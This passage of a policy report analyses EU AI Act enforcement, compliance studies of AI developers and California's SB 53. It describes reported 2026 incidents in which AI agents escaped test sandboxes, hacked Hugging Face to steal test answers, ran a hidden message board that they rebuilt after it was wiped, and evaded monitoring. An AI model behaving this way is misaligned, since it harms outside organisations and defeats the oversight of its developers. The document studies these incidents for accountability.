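The second exception depends on the supply of evaluators, which is limited. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer can proceed but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer sets the fee, timetable and security conditions, so it has some influence over whether anyone suitable applies.

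The first draft of the code, as quoted by The Decoder, asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office and outside evaluators. The final passage does not mention the office as a tester.

Even when outsiders run the tests, the developer may interpret the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside groups chose their own methods, but the developer's experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. The Code improves on this by requiring the developer to attach any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can then compare these reports with the developer's account.

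After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators have more freedom to publish than most pre-release testers have had, but the public is already using the model by the time they test it.

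### Internal control and notified bodies

For comparison, Article 43 of the Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, two routes to market. Under one, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

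The other route uses a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's quality management system and documentation, can require more tests or run its own, and issues a certificate if the AI system complies. A provider that needs the certificate cannot lawfully sell the AI system without it.

Providers use internal control for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, education and credit scoring. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may choose internal control only if it has applied official European standards or specifications. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body.

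The Code is close to internal control, except that a regulator receives the file and outsiders usually run some of the tests. Evaluators under the Code report their findings but don't issue certificates, so their conclusions block a release only if the developer or the Commission acts on them. The EU therefore requires stronger outside approval for some facial recognition software than for the most capable foundation models. One reason may be that assessors of ordinary products can use established standards, while methods for measuring a model's ability to escape human control are still changing quickly.

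### What a signature changes

Signing the Code does not make a developer legally compliant. The Future of Life Institute points out that codes of practice carry no presumption of conformity. Under such a presumption, authorities would treat a company as compliant unless they could show otherwise. The Act gives this presumption to companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

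In practice, signatories benefit from lighter supervision. The AI Office mainly checks whether they keep to the Code, and the Commission has promised them more trust. Christoph adds that a developer outside the Code can expect more information requests and will have to answer in more detail. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This presumably lowers the fine for a company that tried to keep them, but the Act does not say by how much.

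None of the four grounds for a fine mentions the Code. If a developer signs the Code and then skips a promised test, the Commission still has to show that the developer broke the Act, and the broken promise is only evidence of that. The ground for false information covers answers to formal requests, but developers send their model reports without one. If a report is misleading, the Commission may therefore need to request the same information formally before it can rely on that ground.

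The AI Office seems to have started doing so. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says the requests of August 2026 included additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. He also concludes that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If so, the Code sets the standard in practice even for companies that refused to sign it.

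### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list.

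Meta and xAI have been more willing to make promises that are not legally binding. In September 2026, both signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French initiative, and promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

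### How well developers have kept their promises

Developers publish their own accounts of compliance. Just before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Outside researchers have tried to check such accounts, mostly using what the companies choose to publish.

The most direct test covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on documents available by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their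 colleagues.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9 percent, but 17 percent fits the individual scores it reports.) They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with 92 percent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically.

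A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The pattern is still informative, because all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only Anthropic reported having a programme to detect threats from insiders. The wording of the promises also made scoring harder. For example, Meta earned the point for "protecting children" through its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

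In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

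Many of the weaknesses are in areas the Code covers. The Code asks for measurable risk tiers, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on vague words such as "severe". Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The study assumed that companies follow their frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. Its example of a broken promise is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without publishing the test results promised in its framework. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

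Another comparison is more favorable to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Much of the Code therefore covers practices that several developers already said they followed, although the study did not test whether they did so or complied with the law.

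The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to early June and survey answers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The index covers much more than the Code, and some indicators reflect the Institute's own views, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence or took part in the Institute's survey.

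| Developer | Code of Practice | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | Signed | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | Refused | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Not scored | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Not scored | None published | F |

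Signing the Code was a poor predictor of a developer's grade. Meta refused to sign it but did better than Mistral, which signed all of it and came last. Mistral had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it had not published a full one by the summer of 2026. It may have sent one to the AI Office in confidence, since the Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

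According to the index, xAI has no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release. This gap is harder to explain away, because that link is the core of the chapter xAI signed. All of this evidence predates August 2026, so it cannot show whether the threat of fines has changed what developers do.

### Arguments for and against self-assessment

A developer's staff already know things about their model that an outsider may need weeks to learn. That knowledge is valuable, since METR's employee had to work inside Anthropic to find a flaw in its monitoring system. But knowledge alone is not enough, because it took an outsider to look for the flaw.

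Self-assessment is also fast. The Code expects developers to run light tests at set points throughout training, and bringing in an outside team each time would slow the work badly. Speed is a good reason to let developers do much of the testing, but a weaker reason to let them alone decide whether the results are acceptable, because they make that decision much less often.

Cost is an argument against outside audits mainly for small companies. An audit costing 1 million would take 0.005 percent of the hypothetical firm's annual turnover of 20 billion. The Code already lets smaller developers write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

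A more serious concern is that a full account of a model's biological tests could help someone planning an attack. But a developer can withhold that information from the public and still give it to a regulator. Under the Code, the AI Office receives unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. That exception could leave gaps in a report if an American developer has tested its model with classified material.

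The main objection to self-assessment is that a company selling a model has a conflict of interest when it judges the model's risk. Separating the risk team from the product team helps only if the risk team can prevail when they disagree, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Defenders can reply that a developer risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office, but that threat deters lying better than it deters managers from sincerely reading ambiguous results in the company's favour.

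Vague thresholds make this worse, and the Code gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A company must record each departure from its own framework, so making more precise promises may leave it with more breaches to report. It can also rewrite a promise before the promise becomes inconvenient. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

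Some changes of this kind may be reasonable because the field is young and early thresholds were partly guesses. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment unless the company explains the change. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to log every change and the reasons for it, so the AI Office will know why a threshold moved even if the public does not.

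A developer can also report selectively without writing anything false. It might run ten versions of a test and describe only the three that went well, or choose a test that the model was likely to pass. The Code requires developers to report all results relevant to understanding the risks, and the AI Office can ask for many more samples than the minimum of five. But the office can only ask about tests it knows of, and the developer decides which ones are relevant.

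In November 2026 several civil-society groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Office has too few specialists to repeat every evaluation, but it could repeat a few, chosen without warning, under its power to investigate systemic risks. It would first have to consult the AI Board. A developer that did not know which results the office would check would have a reason to report all of them accurately.

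## The first EU inquiries: OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' computers. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days later, and by October it had sent both companies formal questions. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings against either. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests.

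### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour to see their full ability. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had no direct internet access but got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to steal the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The prototype carried out most of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

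Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* takes its dates from Hugging Face's report. The first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered the company's live systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, after about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It went to the police and published a notice on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

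OpenAI said in July that its security team had found the activity internally, but later accounts reflect less well on its monitoring. The behaviour behind the breach emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report. Two OpenAI employees gave a conference talk on 5 August, which Küsters summarises in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Separate copies of the models had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared working attacks. OpenAI found the board, wiped it and closed the flaws behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The monitoring system meant to catch such behaviour missed it. The activity came to light about two months after it began, because heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

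OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face, which could help the Commission to show negligence. The 91-page outside report by METR and Redwood Research, another research group, is little help on this point because it does not assess how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June. OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

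### Anthropic and three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

All six used a test environment built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed until the review.

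| Model | What happened | After signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company with the same name as the invented target, and reached login details and several hundred rows of live data | It carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | It reasoned that it was still in a simulation and carried on |
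| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

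Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to act as intended. It concedes in its report that carefully checking the internet connections before testing and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A regulator could use that admission as evidence of negligence. But if Anthropic had not looked, the regulator might never have had a case, since none of the victims had raised an alarm in up to three months.

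### How the Commission responded

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had briefed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Their account conflicts with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a blog post, although the officials did not say how much notice they had. One of them said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

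News reports then gave different dates and recipients for the first formal requests. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen published the same day, reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, while a separate set of requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with copyright rules. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the two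 cases as the first test of the law.

Two speeches by Virkkunen, both quoted by Constantin, help reconcile these reports. On 9 October she told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. In Dublin on 14 October she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, the same three she had given Euractiv in August. The first requests therefore went out in August and concerned developers' general safety practices. Formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches followed in October.

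It is less clear whether the two companies also received the August safety questions. Virkkunen named no recipients, and *More than 30 AI companies were covered* (2026) reports that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were on the longer list. She told Euractiv that some leading developers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Both companies had been talking to the Commission since July, so they may have been among those developers.

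The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission's formal requests asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which the scientific panel had discussed on 9 October.

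A separate incident raises the question of whether OpenAI reported on time. Its agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the case became public only around the start of September. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but refused to say when. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". A late report would be easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment, because the main evidence would be the dates when OpenAI learned of its models' role and when it filed.

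*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission might open formal proceedings against the two companies that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing both companies' replies. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law. Meanwhile, California has sued OpenAI under state law over the Hugging Face breach.

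### Whether the Act covers a test

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because it involved an internal evaluation of an unreleased model, and Küsters reads the duty to report serious incidents as applying only to models already on the market.

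That argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's internal research model. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a released product available in Europe, as Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. If Sol was on the European market when the test ran, the exemption for work before marketing does not obviously apply to it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards that it never offered to customers, or that the prototype was mainly responsible. For Anthropic, much depends on whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already on sale when each break-in happened. Its public report does not date each incident, but the Commission can ask for the dates.

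A broader argument for applying the Act rests on the wording of Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of models with systemic risk. The word "development" would add little if everything before the sale were exempt. Bloomberg's sources make the related point that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI, as the provider of a model already on the market, had properly considered that agents might escape from its research environment, without needing to show that a particular test was unlawful.

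The companies can answer this too, because Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and a research prototype is not legally a general-purpose AI model. "Development" could then refer to risks that arise during development but remain in the finished product, such as a hidden flaw in its training data. A court would have to decide which reading better fits the broadly worded exemption.

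The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory. This exception seems designed for planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients. It is a poor fit for agents that accidentally escaped and attacked real companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to stay inside a laboratory.

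The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, gives this some support. Under it, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products might not qualify for this exemption. Using a model only in a hacking test looks more like an internal process, at least until the model copies other people's data. Recitals guide how courts interpret the law but do not themselves create duties.

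Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption covers these incidents, Lagodinsky said, the Act needs updating, because the danger arises once the technology exists, even before launch. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Both arguments are stronger as reasons for the Act to cover such incidents than as evidence that it already does. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

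Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, was more pessimistic, telling MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose a fine. That overlooks Article 93, but the point partly holds in these cases, because withdrawing a product would not stop a company from running an unreleased model on its own computers.

Timing could also make it harder for the Commission to fine the companies. Every known break-in at Hugging Face and the three other organisations happened before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply, although the duties in Article 55 already applied. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before that date, or can fine them only for failings that continued after it. A misleading answer to one of the October requests would not raise this problem.

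### What a decision would mean for internal testing

If the exemption covers the incidents, a developer could run its most capable models internally for months without reporting a break-in to the AI Office under the Act. It would still have to assess the model before selling it, and other laws, such as those on hacking and data protection, would still apply. But developers mostly test for dangerous abilities before release, often with the safeguards turned off, so the Act would not apply at the stage when an escape could do the most harm. Developers would also have a reason to keep describing a model as research while they used it for more and more of their own work. Küsters proposes a dedicated channel for reporting incidents in pre-release tests, and cites aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

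A decision that the Act applies would make containment a legal duty. Developers would have to check that a test environment is sealed, monitor it during the test and verify the work of outside partners such as Irregular. They would probably also have to report a serious breach within the five days the Code allows. Both companies say they are already doing some of this. In an August technical report, OpenAI (2026) lists tighter network controls, better monitoring and a central incident team. OpenAI had admitted in July that its new controls would slow research. A legal duty would make it harder to relax them when a rival gets ahead.

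However, such a decision might discourage companies from looking for their own failures. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily and found three break-ins that nobody had reported. If every discovery could lead to a fine, a less careful developer might decide not to search. The Commission could reduce this risk by lowering fines for companies that disclose failures promptly. It could also treat a failure to check the logs as negligence.

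The Commission might also decide more narrowly, finding that OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol was inadequate without settling the status of pure research models. That would be easier to defend in court, but developers would remain unsure about the models that worry safety researchers most. Binding commitments from either company would leave the whole question open.

### How long a case might take

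The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is the best guide to how quickly it acts. The table shows where its main early cases stood at the end of 2025.

| Platform and subject | Opened | Outcome by the end of 2025 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: verification badges, advertising records, researchers' access to data | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
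| X: illegal content and disinformation | December 2023 | No decision | More than 24 months |
| TikTok: advertising records | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | About 21 months |
| AliExpress: illegal products and other matters | March 2024 | Binding commitments on most points, June 2025; preliminary finding of a breach on the rest | 15 months for the commitments |
| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the rewards, August 2024 | 3.5 months |
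| Facebook and Instagram: several matters, including child safety | April and May 2024 | Preliminary findings on some points, no decision | More than 19 months |
| Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach, no decision | 14 months |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos: protection of children | May 2025 | No decision | 7 months |

In more than two years, the Commission imposed a single fine under this law, but it kept opening cases. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), by the European think tank CFG, counted 19 enforcement actions between May and the autumn of 2025, mostly about protecting children. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over sexualised images that its AI tool Grok had produced, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Alexandra Geese, a member of the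 European Parliament, complained at CPDP, a data protection conference, that slow investigations had undermined public confidence in the regulators.

The Commission has moved faster under other rules. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, about 13 months after opening the cases. Those cases concerned fairly specific duties, such as Apple's duty to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The question of whether OpenAI adequately assessed the risk of an escape is much vaguer, and closer to the unresolved case about disinformation on X.

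So far the AI cases are moving about as fast as the first one against X. The Commission sent X a formal request in October 2023 and opened proceedings that December. If it opens a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and takes as long as it did to fine X, the decision will come in December 2028, almost two and a half years after the Hugging Face breach. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A settlement as quick as TikTok Lite's would come by May 2027, but TikTok only had to drop one feature. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to change how they test their models, and the AI Office would need some way to check that they had done so.

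## California: published safety frameworks and the lawsuit against OpenAI

California can act against a developer of foundation models in two ways. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can also use older laws that apply to every business, and in November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta used them to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Those older laws contain no exemption for research on unreleased models, so the legal question that may hold up the European Commission matters much less in California.

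### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required leading developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would also have had to be able to shut the models down and have outside auditors examine their safety practices every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

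Wiener's second bill, SB 53, originally required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Another analysis, by the California Assembly, lists more concessions: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm, and contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

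Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. An auditor under the bill might have noticed that OpenAI monitored its test environment poorly. But OpenAI's agents began misbehaving in May and broke into Hugging Face in July, so a yearly audit could easily have come too early or too late to catch them.

### What SB 53 requires

The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. The act does not cover equally capable models built with less computing power. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their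 affiliates. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions.

The act is concerned with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

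- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover models used only internally. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making any material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

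When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

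Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports. These reports stay confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. Because the penalty clause mentions only large developers, a smaller frontier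 developer that conceals an incident would break the law but apparently could not be fined under SB 53.

### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The state relies mostly on what the developer reports, unless someone inside the company speaks up.

The act therefore bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the employee monthly updates and normally inform directors of the reports at least once a quarter.

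An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because they rarely have access to the messages in which managers discussed dismissing them.

The main weakness is that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors would not qualify, and an engineer who maintains the network on which a model escaped might not either. An older California law still protects other employees who report legal violations.

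Such a witness could be valuable in OpenAI's case because the outside investigators did not examine how the company handled its early warnings. An employee who took part in those decisions could tell the attorney general what managers knew and whether anyone proposed stopping the tests.

### How publication makes a promise enforceable

Most of the leading developers had published safety policies before SB 53, but no authority could penalise them simply for departing from one. Under SB 53, the departure is itself a violation. Suppose the invented firm's framework promises four weeks of tests for biological risks before each release, and the firm stops after one week. In the EU, the broken promise would only be evidence of a breach. In California, the attorney general could prove a violation by comparing the framework with the test logs, and would not have to show that four weeks were necessary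 or that the model was dangerous.

That makes it much easier to find a violation, but it also lets the company write the rule. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A firm that promised only to "consider" further tests would be almost impossible to catch in a violation. The ban on misleading statements prevents a company from describing weak precautions as strong, but does not require strong ones.

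OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, has sections on "systemic risk" and its acceptance, which are terms from the EU's Code, and sorts risks into the Code's four compulsory categories. A promise that OpenAI made with European regulators in mind can therefore lead to a penalty in California. The promises about harmful manipulation, one of the four categories, may be an exception, because SB 53 defines a framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risks and does not list manipulation among them.

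### The alleged violations of SB 53

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules in two sets of cases. The first concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that this was the first model OpenAI rated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The group argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

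OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that this was a misreading, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. OpenAI clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model. If a developer can decide what a promise means on the day it would otherwise break it, the promise restrains it very little. A court could also decide that a company should not benefit from its own unclear drafting.

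The second accusation is harder to explain as a matter of wording. Forlini reports that the new framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in the four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but published no tiers for any of them. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

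OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet particular regulations. But SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, whatever its purpose. OpenAI could better defend itself by arguing that it assigned the tiers but left them out of its reports. It would then have to explain why those reports did not summarise the results, as the act requires for catastrophic risks. The attorney general could obtain the internal assessments to establish whether OpenAI assigned the tiers.

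Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. But the act doesn't specify how to count violations, and if a court counted each of the four missing tiers separately for all three releases, the maximum would be $12 million.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the break-in

At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

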